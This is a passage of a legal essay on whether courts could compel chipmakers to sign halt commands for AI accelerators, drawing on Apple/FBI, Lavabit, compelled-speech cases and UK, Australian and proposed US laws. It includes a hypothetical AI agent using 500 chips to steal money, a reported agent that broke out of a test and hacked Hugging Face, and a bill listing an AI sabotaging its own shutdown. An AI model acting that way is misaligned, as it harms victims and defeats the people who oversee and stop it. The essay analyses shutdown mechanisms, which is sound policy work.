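The telephone cases also affect how quickly a court could act. In Mountain Bell, the Ninth Circuit said a telephone company should have notice and a chance to be heard before a judge orders it to help with electronic surveillance. It suggested that the judge consider factors including whether there are alternatives, how heavy the burden is, whether a narrower order would interfere less, and whether the government can fully compensate the company. The Third Circuit went further and held that the Constitution requires a hearing on the burden before a court compels a trace.

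Neither ruling was about chips, but a chipmaker would ask for the same treatment. A hearing can be held quickly. Pym arranged a conference call on the same day prosecutors asked her to cancel the San Bernardino hearing. If publicity would warn the criminals, a judge can hear from the chipmaker's lawyers privately.

Compensation would be harder to arrange, because the $72 million a day in the example above would be a loss to the chips' owners and users, who might learn of the hearing only after their machines had stopped. A fair price for the chipmaker's work in signing the halt command would be easy to calculate with ordinary accounting. The Third Circuit recommended that method in Penn Bell when New Jersey Bell complained that there was no usual price for a trace.

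## Is a forced signature forced speech?

The Constitution may forbid an order that the All Writs Act allows. Apple argued that Pym's order violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and the Fifth Amendment, which stops the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without due process. The case ended before Pym ruled on either argument. A chipmaker could make both arguments even if Congress authorised forced halts, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

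### From code to speech

Apple began with cases that treat computer code as speech. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein sued over an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that its source code was expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion about encryption programs that a law professor wanted to post on his website. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended the principle to a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Judges compared code to a musical score, which conveys ideas even though most people can't read it.

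These cases helped Apple less than its supporters suggested. The Ninth Circuit vacated the *Bernstein* ruling later in 1999, as EPIC notes, so it did not bind Pym. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist who gave evidence in all three cases, conceded in Princeton CITP's *Apple/FBI* that his side mostly lost *Corley*. The *Corley* judges agreed that code was speech but still let a court ban the program because of what it did. All three cases also involved people who wanted to publish code, whereas Apple objected to being made to write it.

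Apple relied on the rule against compelled speech. In *West Virginia Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plate. When the government dictates what someone must say, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less intrusive measure would serve it.

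Neuenschwander, the Apple engineer, explained that writing GovtOS would involve expression because programmers choose a language, a vocabulary, ways to organise and transform data, and the comments that explain the code to other people. Two teams following Pym's order could have written quite different programs.

Apple also said the order favoured one side of a political argument. It wrote in its motion, excerpted in iClarified's *Apple Files Motion Opposing Court Order That Would Force It to Build* (2016), that it had "announced the value it placed on data security" and on privacy by leaving a backdoor out of iOS 8. The government disagreed and wanted Apple to write code expressing the opposite position. Apple called this viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow.

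Ryan Calo, a law professor, called the idea that software has a viewpoint "pretty novel" in Stanford CIS's *Analyzing Apple's Argument That First Amendment Applies to Its Code*. The idea is also hard to limit to software. A carmaker that left out seat belts could say the omission expressed its belief in personal choice, but a law requiring seat belts would still be a safety law.

### Code that nobody would read

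The U.S. Department of Justice answered that the legal system often makes people say things they would rather not. Witnesses must testify, and companies must hand over documents. Apple itself had asked a court in 2011 to make Samsung produce source code.

Prosecutors then argued that GovtOS would be functional rather than expressive. They said Apple could name its variables and word its comments however it liked, as long as the program worked. They also said the code would have no audience, because nobody outside Apple would see it. They cited a 2011 appeals court ruling that an order to speak raises less concern when a government agency is the only listener.

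The prosecutors' main precedent was *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (*FAIR*, 2006). Congress had threatened to withdraw federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and said that helping its recruiters, for example by sending emails for them, was compelled speech. The Supreme Court ruled against the schools, reasoning that the law regulated their conduct and that the emails were incidental. It compared the law to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates conduct even though it may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. Prosecutors said that Pym's order to remove barriers from a phone likewise regulated conduct, and that any speech was incidental.

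Apple replied that the government had this backwards, because the FBI would be the one trying passcodes on the phone and Apple's part would be writing. Apple said the government's theory would let officials make an artist paint a poster for a permissible purpose such as military recruitment. It also argued that *FAIR* was about conditions on federal funding. That distinction is weak, because the Supreme Court said in *FAIR* that Congress could have imposed the same requirement directly.

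To answer the objection that GovtOS would have no audience, Apple cited *Spence v. Washington* (1974), in which the Supreme Court protected a student's display of an upside-down flag although the record did not show that any member of the public had seen it. But the student had hung the flag from his window for people to see, while GovtOS was supposed to remain secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Apple, had a better example in the Court's holding that officials cannot make people sign a loyalty oath to receive a benefit, even if only the government reads it. Still, an oath states a belief in plain words, unlike a program that switches off an erase function.

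Relatives of the San Bernardino victims supported the government in *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Clayborn, Godoy and colleagues, 2016), comparing GovtOS to unlocking a door. They cited *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), in which the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect trading software whose users were meant to follow its buy and sell signals mechanically. They also argued that Apple's name for the program, GovtOS, made clear that any message in it came from the government.

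They wrote that if GovtOS was speech at all, a court should apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could not burden much more speech than necessary. A court following *Corley* might well have chosen that test, because the government cared about what GovtOS did and not how Apple wrote it.

If Pym had applied strict scrutiny, the government could have lost. Investigating a terrorist attack is a compelling interest, but the San Bernardino police chief had said there was a "reasonably good chance" that the phone held nothing of value. By late March the FBI could also get into the phone without forcing anyone to write code.

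### An endorsement or a key in a lock

If the FBI had written the program itself, Apple could not have objected to writing code. It would have had to argue that the signature alone was speech.

EFF, representing 46 technologists including Martin Hellman and Ron Rivest, two of the inventors of digital signatures, argued that a forced signature is forced speech. It compared Pym's order to making Apple write a letter in favour of backdoors and put an unforgeable signature on it. In EFF's view, Apple's signature conveys that the code came from Apple or has its approval, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it is safe to run. Jennifer Granick of Stanford called the signature "a promise that Apple believes this code is safe for you to run" in Stanford CIS's *Apple-FBI Fight Asks*.

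Members of a cryptography mailing list disagreed about whether a forced signature is forced speech in a thread titled *EFF amicus brief in support of Apple*. One member, quoted by Leichter (2016), called the signature "simply a numeric code that opens a 'smart lock'". Another replied that by this reasoning the police could force a suspect to sign a confession as long as they wrote it for him.

The arithmetic of signing supports the lock comparison. In the earlier example, a program with the hash 4 always received the signature 16, so the signer had no words to choose. But a handwritten signature also looks much the same on every document, and its meaning comes from the decision to sign. A digital signature can therefore be both an endorsement and a key, and a judge would have to ask which of the two the government wanted.

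The FBI wanted Apple's signature so that the phone would accept a program, and it dropped the case once it could get into the phone without the signature. It did not need anyone to believe that Apple approved, although EFF thought the government wanted the signature because of the message it conveys.

Neil Richards, a law professor who backed Apple, argued in *Apple's "Code = Speech" Mistake* (2016) that an Apple victory on First Amendment grounds would be dangerous, because if all software is speech, companies can challenge almost any law that regulates software. EFF answered that most safety rules concern how a product works rather than what it expresses, so courts would judge them less strictly.

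Richards did see merit in a narrower argument, which Appel quoted. Apple would be falsely certifying a security update as genuine, which could be a "compelled false communication in a relationship of trust". Richards described the law on this point as underdeveloped.

Apple's signature on GovtOS would not clearly have deceived anyone. The program would really have come from Apple, unaltered. The county, which owned the phone, had agreed to the search. Other customers might have trusted Apple's signatures less, but the order was public and they would have known that Apple objected. A commenter on Appel's article compared Apple to a hostage who says on camera that his captors are treating him well, which nobody takes as his opinion.

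EFF replied that giving a speaker the chance to disown a message does not make it lawful to compel that message. Several compelled-speech cases can reasonably be read this way, although in *FAIR* the justices gave weight to the schools' freedom to criticise the military. A secret order would be more troubling than Pym's because customers would take the signature as the company's free decision, and the company could not correct them.

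### Rulings since 2016

The Supreme Court has strengthened the rule against compelled speech since the Apple case. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites with messages she opposed. Apple would cite that ruling today. But both sides in *303 Creative* agreed that the websites were expressive, and the designer was making them for people to read.

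*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but a majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Silva (2026), in *Expressive Software Development*, argues that programmers now work much like editors, assembling applications from code that others wrote, and that courts should stop comparing them to authors writing in a foreign language. If judges accepted the comparison to editors, *Moody* could help a company that objected to assembling a program like GovtOS.

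*Moody* offers less support for treating a signature as speech when a computer produces it automatically. The majority did not decide whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a feed might not be expressive if the company leaves the decisions to an AI system, because a person may no longer be making the expressive choice.

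In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's main reason for the law, keeping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, had nothing to do with what anyone said on the app. It also gave considerable weight to the government's judgment about national security.

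A government defending a chip halt would argue that its reason, stopping a dangerous machine, is also unrelated to anyone's message. *TikTok* would help the government most if Congress had passed a law on the subject, because the justices in that case deferred to a decision that Congress and the president had made after years of study. A judge acting alone under the All Writs Act would have no such decision to defer to.

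Lower courts have been cautious about treating what AI systems do as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A court later ruled that the government had retaliated against the AI company Anthropic for expressing its views. That ruling concerned punishment for speech the company had chosen to make, so it does not settle whether an order to sign compels speech.

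### Halt commands as speech

If a halt required new firmware, a chipmaker could make nearly all of Apple's arguments. Its engineers would spend weeks or months writing a program the company opposed. NVIDIA could describe the lack of a kill switch in its GPUs as a statement of its beliefs. It would also face the same replies Apple did, including that nobody outside the company needs to read the code.

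If the halt is already built into the chip, the chipmaker has much less basis for a free-speech claim. The command is little more than a signed list of chips, and nobody chooses how to organise it or writes comments in it for other programmers. The chip follows the command mechanically, as traders were supposed to follow the software's instructions in *Vartuli*.

In 2016, someone asked EFF whether its theory would let a company ignore an order to shut down an illegally polluting factory, since the chief executive would have to speak to give the instruction. EFF answered that such an order might compel some speech, but that the burden was incidental and the government's interest could well justify it. An order to stop 500 accelerators being used to steal money looks more like the factory order than like the order to write GovtOS.

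The chipmaker could still argue that customers would take its signature to mean it agrees with the halt. It could largely prevent that misunderstanding by designing the chip with a separate key for halt commands and announcing that a signature made with this key means only that the command is authentic. The signature would then be accurate even if the chipmaker thought the halt was a mistake. The argument would be more plausible if the chipmaker used the same key for halts and ordinary updates.

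If the chips run on a licence that expires, the court would halt them by ordering the company not to sign a renewal, rather than by forcing it to sign. If a signature is speech, that order restricts speech in advance, which courts call a prior restraint and presume to be unconstitutional. But renewing licences is part of a commercial service, and a server would probably issue thousands of renewals without anyone reviewing each one. A judge would probably treat the ban as an order to stop supplying a customer. The company's speech argument would be more useful against a customer who sued to make it resume signing.

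When the signing key is split among several holders, each has to consider whether the halt is justified, so a signature comes closer to expressing an opinion. Forcing a holder to sign would be like telling a committee member how to vote. But the Supreme Court held in *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011) that a legislator's vote is not the legislator's own speech, because it exercises a share of a power that belongs to the public. A government could argue the same about a key holder's signature, particularly if the holder is a regulator. A private company would have a stronger argument that its signature is its own speech, since it has no duty to act for the public unless a law creates one.

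If a court did apply strict scrutiny to a halt order, an emergency could satisfy it. Stopping a theft or an attack in progress is a stronger interest than searching a dead man's phone. A command that lists 500 chips would also be narrow, and the judge could let the chipmaker say publicly that it signed under protest. The government would still have to explain why it could not cut the power or disconnect the network instead. It would have more trouble justifying a halt to every chip of one model when only some were dangerous.

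A wide halt would also affect speech by people other than the chipmaker, because many accelerators run chatbots, translation services and search engines that people would be unable to use. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that New York could close a bookshop where customers were engaging in prostitution without raising a First Amendment problem, because the reason for the closure had nothing to do with books. A court would probably treat a halt aimed at theft the same way, but it would not do so if officials had ordered the halt because they disliked a model's answers.

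### Due process and forced labour

Apple argued briefly that the order violated due process. It said the government wanted to conscript a company with almost no connection to the crime and make its engineers spend weeks in a secure facility doing work that went against their values. Apple called this an arbitrary deprivation of liberty.

Prosecutors compared Apple's claim to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court abandoned that approach in the 1930s, and judges now uphold most economic regulation if it has a rational purpose. Clayborn and colleagues added that a court order to help carry out a valid search warrant in a terrorism case was not arbitrary. Apple denied that it was reviving *Lochner* and said its concern was personal autonomy. But it took that idea from decisions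 about matters such as marriage, which have little in common with a company's choice of which software to write. A chipmaker asked for a few minutes' work on a signature would have an even weaker claim.

The owners of the chips may have a better due process claim, because they would lose the use of their property. The government normally has to give people a hearing before it takes their property, but the Supreme Court has long made exceptions for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let city officials seize and destroy poultry they believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. A halt order would be easier to defend if it expired after a few days and owners could quickly ask a judge to exempt their machines.

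Apple's talk of conscription also suggests an objection under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and bans "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. Courts have read that ban narrowly when the government requires people to perform public duties. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld a Florida law that required able-bodied men to work on the roads six days a year, send a substitute, or pay. The government can also compel jury service and testimony. An order to a chipmaker would bind the company rather than any particular engineer, and an engineer who did not want to write halt firmware could ordinarily resign.

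## Could the government take the signing key itself?

Many of Apple's objections in 2016 concerned work it did not want to do. With Apple's signing key, the FBI could have tried to do that work itself, a possibility prosecutors raised in footnote 9 of their 10 March brief.

The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in a footnote that it had not asked for Apple's source code and "private electronic signature" because it thought Apple would find that request "less palatable". It added that handing them over, if Apple preferred, might mean less work for Apple's programmers. Elmer-DeWitt (2016), in *The DOJ Threatens to Seize Apple's Crown Jewels*, read this as a policeman's offer to do things the easy way or the hard way. Some lawyers called such a demand the "nuclear option", according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *This Could Be the Government's 'Nuclear Option' in Its Fight With Apple* (2016),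 but a person close to the government said the department did not intend to press the point.

Apple replied in its own footnote, calling the passage an implicit threat with "catastrophic security implications" and saying prosecutors had either misunderstood the technology or recklessly disregarded the risks.

The threat had some legal logic because, as Sanchez (2016) pointed out in *How Apple Could Lose By Winning*, courts routinely order companies to hand over things they already have. Under such an order, Apple could no longer have objected to writing code, but it could still have made its arguments about Congress and security. Sanchez worried that if Apple won only because a court could not make it write code, the FBI would come back to demand the signature or the key.

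### Lavabit's keys

The one case prosecutors cited in the footnote concerned Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users, which Ladar Levison owned and ran. In June 2013 the FBI wanted to know whom one user was writing to and when. The court sealed the user's name, but *Will Apple Go the Way of Lavabit?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2016) identifies him as Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents about US surveillance.

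On 28 June a magistrate judge authorised a pen/trap device, the email equivalent of a pen register, for that one account. The statute behind the order requires providers to supply the "information, facilities, and technical assistance" needed to install such a device. Levison told agents the same day that he did not intend to comply, according to the appeals court's opinion in *In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014).

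Two weeks later Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it when the 60-day order ended, or earlier if his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what he gave it.

On 16 July prosecutors obtained a warrant for everything needed to decrypt the user's messages, including Lavabit's private keys. Levison appeared in court that day without a lawyer. He agreed to let the FBI install its device but objected to handing over the keys. The FBI installed it, but the traffic it recorded was encrypted, and agents could not tell the target's data from anyone else's. Lavabit had only five pairs of keys for all its customers, so a key that decrypted the target's traffic could also decrypt other people's.

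District judge Claude Hilton upheld the warrant on 1 August. He thought it reasonable to trust the government not to collect other users' data, and gave Levison until 5 pm the next day to comply. Shortly before the deadline, Levison delivered the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. Prosecutors, quoted in Techdirt's *Lavabit Tried Giving The Feds Its SSL Key*, complained that the FBI would have to type in 2,560 characters by hand and that one wrong keystroke would make the result useless.

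On 5 August Hilton fined Lavabit and Levison $5,000 a day until they produced the keys in electronic form. Levison did so two days later and closed the service, by which time the FBI had lost six weeks of data. Some accounts, including the Reuters report, incorrectly say he shut down instead of complying.

### What the Fourth Circuit decided

Levison and Lavabit appealed against the contempt finding. In April 2014 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, upheld it without deciding whether the government had been entitled to the keys.

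On appeal, Lavabit argued that the pen/trap statute required it to help attach the device but not to surrender its keys. It had not made that argument to Hilton. Its only objection to producing the keys under the pen/trap order was one sentence from Levison in court, saying that this would compromise all the secure traffic on his network. Agee called that a "vague statement of personal preference". Lavabit had also conceded at the August hearing that the government was entitled to the information it sought.

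An appeals court can sometimes correct an obvious mistake that nobody raised in time, but Lavabit did not argue that Hilton had made one. The judges therefore held that the company had lost the right to challenge the pen/trap order. They rejected the argument that this should be excused because Levison had lacked a lawyer for part of the case.

Lavabit had challenged the warrant in time, partly by arguing that it violated the Fourth Amendment. But Hilton had found Lavabit in contempt of both the pen/trap order and the warrant, and either finding was enough to support the fine. The judges upheld the finding on the pen/trap order and said they "need not, should not, and do not" consider the one on the warrant.

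The prosecutors described the Lavabit case accurately in 2016, since the Fourth Circuit had affirmed sanctions against a company that withheld a key, but the case was weak authority for taking Apple's key. Lavabit's lawyer, Jesse Binnall, told Reuters that the procedural ruling would have little influence elsewhere, and Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* concluded that the power to compel disclosure of a key "remains an open question". Hilton's order shows, however, that a trial judge may grant such a demand after hearing both sides. A chipmaker in Lavabit's position would need to raise every legal objection at the first hearing, including objections to orders that seem less threatening than the demand for the key.

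### Reading messages and authorising software

Even a full ruling against Lavabit might not have covered a signing key. In its appeal brief in *In re Under Seal*, the government defended taking encryption keys to decrypt communications that a court had already authorized the FBI to collect. A signing key cannot decrypt evidence, but it lets its holder tell machines what to do.

Lavabit's keys also proved to customers that they had reached the real Lavabit, so the difference is not absolute. Agee noted that anyone with a private key could impersonate the company's server. But a website can replace a compromised key fairly quickly, while Apple could not change the public key in the boot ROM of a phone it had sold.

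A subpoena collects evidence, and the federal rule on search warrants covers evidence, contraband, the proceeds of crime and property used or meant for use in a crime. An innocent chipmaker's signing key is none of these, which weakens Sanchez's comparison with ordinary demands for documents. Prosecutors would probably have to fall back on the All Writs Act and ask for the key as help in carrying out another order, such as a warrant to seize the chips. They would also have no equivalent of the pen/trap statute, in which Congress had at least told providers to assist.

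The judge would then ask whether the government needed the key or only a signature. In the Lavabit appeal, the government said that agents are usually "happy to let the provider use its own equipment", which keeps the keys secret. Web Policy's *Saving Your Cryptographic Front Door* (2013) saw this as the basis for a possible compromise in which a court would protect most providers' keys but might still rule against one as obstructive as Lavabit. Under that approach, a chipmaker would have a good argument against handing over its key if it offered to sign a lawful halt command promptly, but refusing to sign anything would make the government's demand look more reasonable.

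### Why agents might not get a working key

Levison was able to print his keys, but a large manufacturer may have no readable copy of its signing key. It can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates signatures internally and does not release the key. A Lawfare contributor explained that Apple protects at least one other important key this way, the one that guards customers' backups.

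Sanchez thought Apple's signing keys were probably in such a module too, and that copying them might be impossible. He doubted that this would help Apple much in court, because a judge could order Apple to let the FBI use the module. When Orenstein ruled for Apple in Brooklyn, he had said that the telephone company in *New York Telephone* needed only to "step out of the way". Letting agents use a signing module looks closer to that than writing GovtOS does.

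The agents might still need Apple employees to help them use the key. A Techdirt reader hoped that Apple's module would work only with information known to several trusted employees. If so, a court would have to order each of them to take part, which would be much like ordering the company to sign. Agents who tried to force the module open could lose the key, since manufacturers often design these devices to erase their contents when someone tampers with them.

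The government would also need something to sign, which for the iPhone meant a modified operating system. Prosecutors wrote that even with Apple's keys and source code, the government might not know enough to build one, which seems inconsistent with their footnote. They attributed this point to Neuenschwander, but emptywheel's *DOJ's Clear Threat to Go After Apple's Source Code* traced the words to a passage where he explained why Apple could not give the job to new employees.

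Yarchive's *The FBI's next move* was more optimistic about the FBI's abilities. It guessed that a good reverse engineer could find and change a couple of instructions in Apple's existing software, and that the FBI would then need only a signature, but nobody tested this.

Agents who wanted to halt accelerators with new firmware would face the same problem. It would nearly disappear if the chips had a built-in halt, because the government would then need only the key, the format of the command and the chips' identification numbers.

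If chips needed licences that expire, a copy of the licensing key would let the government keep them running but not halt them, because the maker could still sign renewals. To halt them, the government would have to deprive the maker of the key. Agents could do this by unplugging every module that held the key, without extracting it or knowing how to use it. But every chip that depended on the key would then stop as its licence ran out, wherever it was and whoever owned it.

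### One signature or the whole key

In the earlier example, an AI agent is using 500 accelerators to steal money. If a judge orders the chipmaker to sign a halt command, the company's staff can read the list of chips first and tell her if it includes a hospital's by mistake. The signed command works only on those 500 chips, so officials who want to stop another 500 have to come back to court.

If a judge gave officials the chipmaker's firmware signing key instead of ordering the company to sign a halt command, they could disable a million chips or weaken the protections on a customer's data. Her order might forbid this, but the chips would still accept any firmware signed with the key. In the Lavabit case, other customers had to rely on the government's assurance that it would look at only one account. A thief who copied the key from a government office would not be bound by any assurance,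 and the chipmaker would have to worry about security in two places.

Owners might have some warning, because a chip that can attest to its firmware could let them check for a version the maker had never published. On chips that allow it, the maker could also retire the key, but it would have to get a replacement key installed before anyone misused the old one.

Foreign customers would have particular reason to worry. Software with a trusted signature is valuable to spies, and a Reuters report carried by Fortune noted that some advanced espionage programs attributed to the United States had used digital certificates stolen from Taiwanese companies. Security experts also told Reuters that if an ordinary court order could obtain Apple's source code, other governments would demand the same. If two governments each held a chipmaker's firmware key, both could alter the same machines and neither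 could stop the other.

Taking the firmware key to carry out a halt is much more dangerous than ordering the maker to sign, and it usually adds little benefit. The exception is when the maker refuses to sign, or when officials have reason to think it is helping the people they want to stop.

### A key that can only stop chips

A maker could reduce the danger by building chips that trust two keys. One would authorise firmware, as now. The chip's circuits would accept the other only for a halt command, so whoever held it could stop the chip but not change its software or read its data.

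Handing over such a key would be a much smaller demand. A judge could order the maker to do it without exposing anyone's data, or the maker could agree to give the government a copy in advance. Nobody would then have to force the maker to sign during an emergency, so the arguments about forced speech and forced labour would mostly no longer apply. A court would still have to decide which chips the government could lawfully stop.

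The remaining risk is large. A thief with the halt key could shut down hospital equipment, or threaten to, and might do it again as soon as the owners had recovered. The precautions Petrie suggested for a licensing key, such as splitting it, would limit the damage. So would making every halt expire after a few hours unless someone renewed it. But each precaution would also make a genuine halt slower or less complete.

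How often people use the key also matters. A similar proposal, made in a debate over Apple's backup system, was for a second signing key that would authorise police access. Schneier on Security's *Apple's Cloud Key Vault* objected that Apple would have to use this key every time the police wanted data, and that more than 100 countries might want access. A maker could keep a halt key offline for years, which is safer, but its holders would have to practise to be able to use it within minutes. Having many countries involved would still be a problem, because a government with the key could stop chips in another country. The maker could give each region its own key, but chips move between regions.

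A maker that objects to halts on principle has a further reason not to create a halt-only key. Its best defences are that it has no way to stop its chips and that building one would be burdensome. The key would make its chips safer to halt, but the maker would lose both defences.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. No court had to decide what Apple's signing key was worth. Both sides made short due process arguments in 2016, which emptywheel thought were placeholders for a dispute about taking property. Lavabit never asked Judge Hilton for compensation, although the pen/trap order provided for reasonable expenses.

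A chipmaker would probably start by citing *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Because the owner's main right in a secret is to exclude others from it, disclosure can amount to a taking even if the owner keeps a copy. The U.S. Department of Justice strengthened this argument by quoting Apple's description of its code and signature as its "most confidential trade secrets".

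Government lawyers would reply that seizing property to enforce the criminal law is not a taking for public use. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to compensate an innocent drug distributor whose pills expired while prosecutors held them as evidence. A signing key is not evidence, so the chipmaker could distinguish that case. *United States v. Caltex* (1952) would be harder to distinguish. The Supreme Court there denied payment for oil facilities that the US Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A key taken to stop a dangerous machine might fall under the same emergency exception.

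If the government did owe something, the amount would be hard to fix. Courts usually award the market price, and nobody sells signing keys. Generating a new one costs almost nothing. But if the old public key were fixed in the hardware, the maker might have to replace the chips to restore its customers' security. For a million chips at an assumed $30,000 each:

1,000,000 × $30,000 = $30 billion

The government would argue that most of this was an indirect loss, which courts often exclude, while the maker would argue that it was the main thing taken. Either way, the claim would be unlikely to delay a halt, because an owner can normally sue for compensation only after the government has taken the property.

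## Have legislatures since granted the power that was disputed in 2016?

Apple argued in 2016 that Congress should decide whether companies must help investigators get past the companies' own security. Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Dianne Feinstein, its senior Democrat, published a draft bill on the question, the Compliance with Court Orders Act, on 13 April. The FBI had got into Farook's phone about two weeks earlier.

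The draft would have required a company that received a court order for data to hand it over in an "intelligible format" or give the government whatever technical help it needed to read the data. This duty would have applied only if the company's own product had made the data unreadable. The draft covered makers of devices and software as well as communications companies. It limited such orders to serious crimes and intelligence matters, and the government would have paid reasonable costs.

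Another clause barred officials from requiring or forbidding any particular design. Opponents thought this would have little effect, because a company cannot obey an order for readable data if it sells encryption it cannot undo. The White House declined to support the draft, and the senators never formally introduced it.

Burr and Feinstein's draft would have given prosecutors a much firmer basis for demanding GovtOS. It would not have helped them halt AI accelerators, because it covered court orders for data and a halt produces none. The draft's failure is therefore weak evidence that Congress opposes halts.

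### Britain's notices and Apple's response

The UK passed its Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016. The Act lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with warrants for communications and data. That can include the ability to remove encryption the company applied itself, which goes further than CALEA. The minister must consider the cost and feasibility of the work, and a current or former senior judge must approve the notice. The company must not reveal that it has received one.

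These notices go to "telecommunications operators", a term that includes any company, foreign or domestic, that offers messaging or online storage to people in the UK. Apple received one in January 2025, as The Washington Post reported the following month. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data with keys stored only on the customer's devices. Apple cannot read that data, so it cannot supply it in response to a warrant. According to the Post, the government wanted access to the data of users worldwide.

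On 21 February 2025, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It repeated that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April the tribunal made the bare facts public.

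The US government, which had fought Apple in 2016, now objected to the UK's demand. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said the UK had agreed to drop it. In October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new notice in September, covering only British users' data. Apple still could not offer the setting to new users in the UK. The tribunal had planned to hear the challenge to the first notice in early 2026, but a ruling on that notice might not have settled whether the second was lawful.

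In California, Apple could argue that Congress had never granted the power. The British Parliament had granted it, so Apple had to challenge how ministers had used it. Apple also gave the British government part of what it wanted by withdrawing the iCloud security setting, since Apple can read most iCloud data that the setting does not protect. A chipmaker could not compromise in this way over a halt, because withdrawing a stop function would make its chips harder to stop.

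### Australia's bar on systemic weakness

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, created two kinds of compulsory notice. A technical assistance notice requires a company to help in a way it already can. A technical capability notice requires it to build a new ability. Only the attorney-general can issue a capability notice, with the communications minister's approval. A company that refuses either notice risks a fine of about A$10 million.

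Neither notice may require a company to build a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects "a whole class of technology". A weakness introduced only into devices connected with a particular person is not systemic unless it would probably endanger other people's secure information.

Apple and the FBI could have repeated much of their 2016 argument under this test. The government could have cited Perino's point that the signed copy of GovtOS would run on only one phone. Apple could have cited Neuenschwander's warning that it could adapt the program for another phone in minutes to support its claim that the program endangered everyone else.

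### Could either law stop a chip?

Both countries wrote these laws mainly to get access to data. A British technical capability notice can only require a company to be able to help with warrants and other authorisations for obtaining communications or data, so a minister could not use one to demand a halt command.

Under the British Act, a minister can also issue a national security notice, which requires a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps that the minister considers necessary for national security, including steps to deal with an emergency. A judge must approve this notice too. It could plausibly be used to order a data-centre company to shut down its machines. It would apply to a chipmaker only if the chipmaker was also a telecommunications operator in the UK, perhaps because it ran an online service there. Since the notices are secret, outsiders could not easily tell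 whether a minister had tried this.

Australia's law is a closer fit. It covers makers of equipment and components likely to end up on Australian networks. The kinds of help it lists include using software and changing a service's features, and the help can be for enforcing the law against serious crime. In 2021 Australia also created data disruption warrants, which let two federal agencies alter or delete data on a computer to frustrate a serious crime. If police had such a warrant for the 500 accelerators in the bank-theft example, they might serve the chipmaker with an assistance notice asking it to sign the halt command.

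That would work best for a built-in halt, because the chipmaker would be using an existing function on chips identified in the warrant. Firmware that added a stop function to every chip of one model would look more like a systemic weakness. If a thief could use it to switch off a hospital's computers, that would be a serious weakness even if he could not read any data. Government lawyers could still argue that a stop function is not a weakness because it reveals no data.

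### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI had just disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his office's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu said the federal government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His office also complained that the Department of Commerce had "awkwardly" used an export law against two of Anthropic's models in June.

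The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect computer networks and essential services. Lieu's office published a version of the bill dated 13 July.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

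- stop its AI system from running,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and
- shut the system down.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential work to a backup. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

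- The system, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
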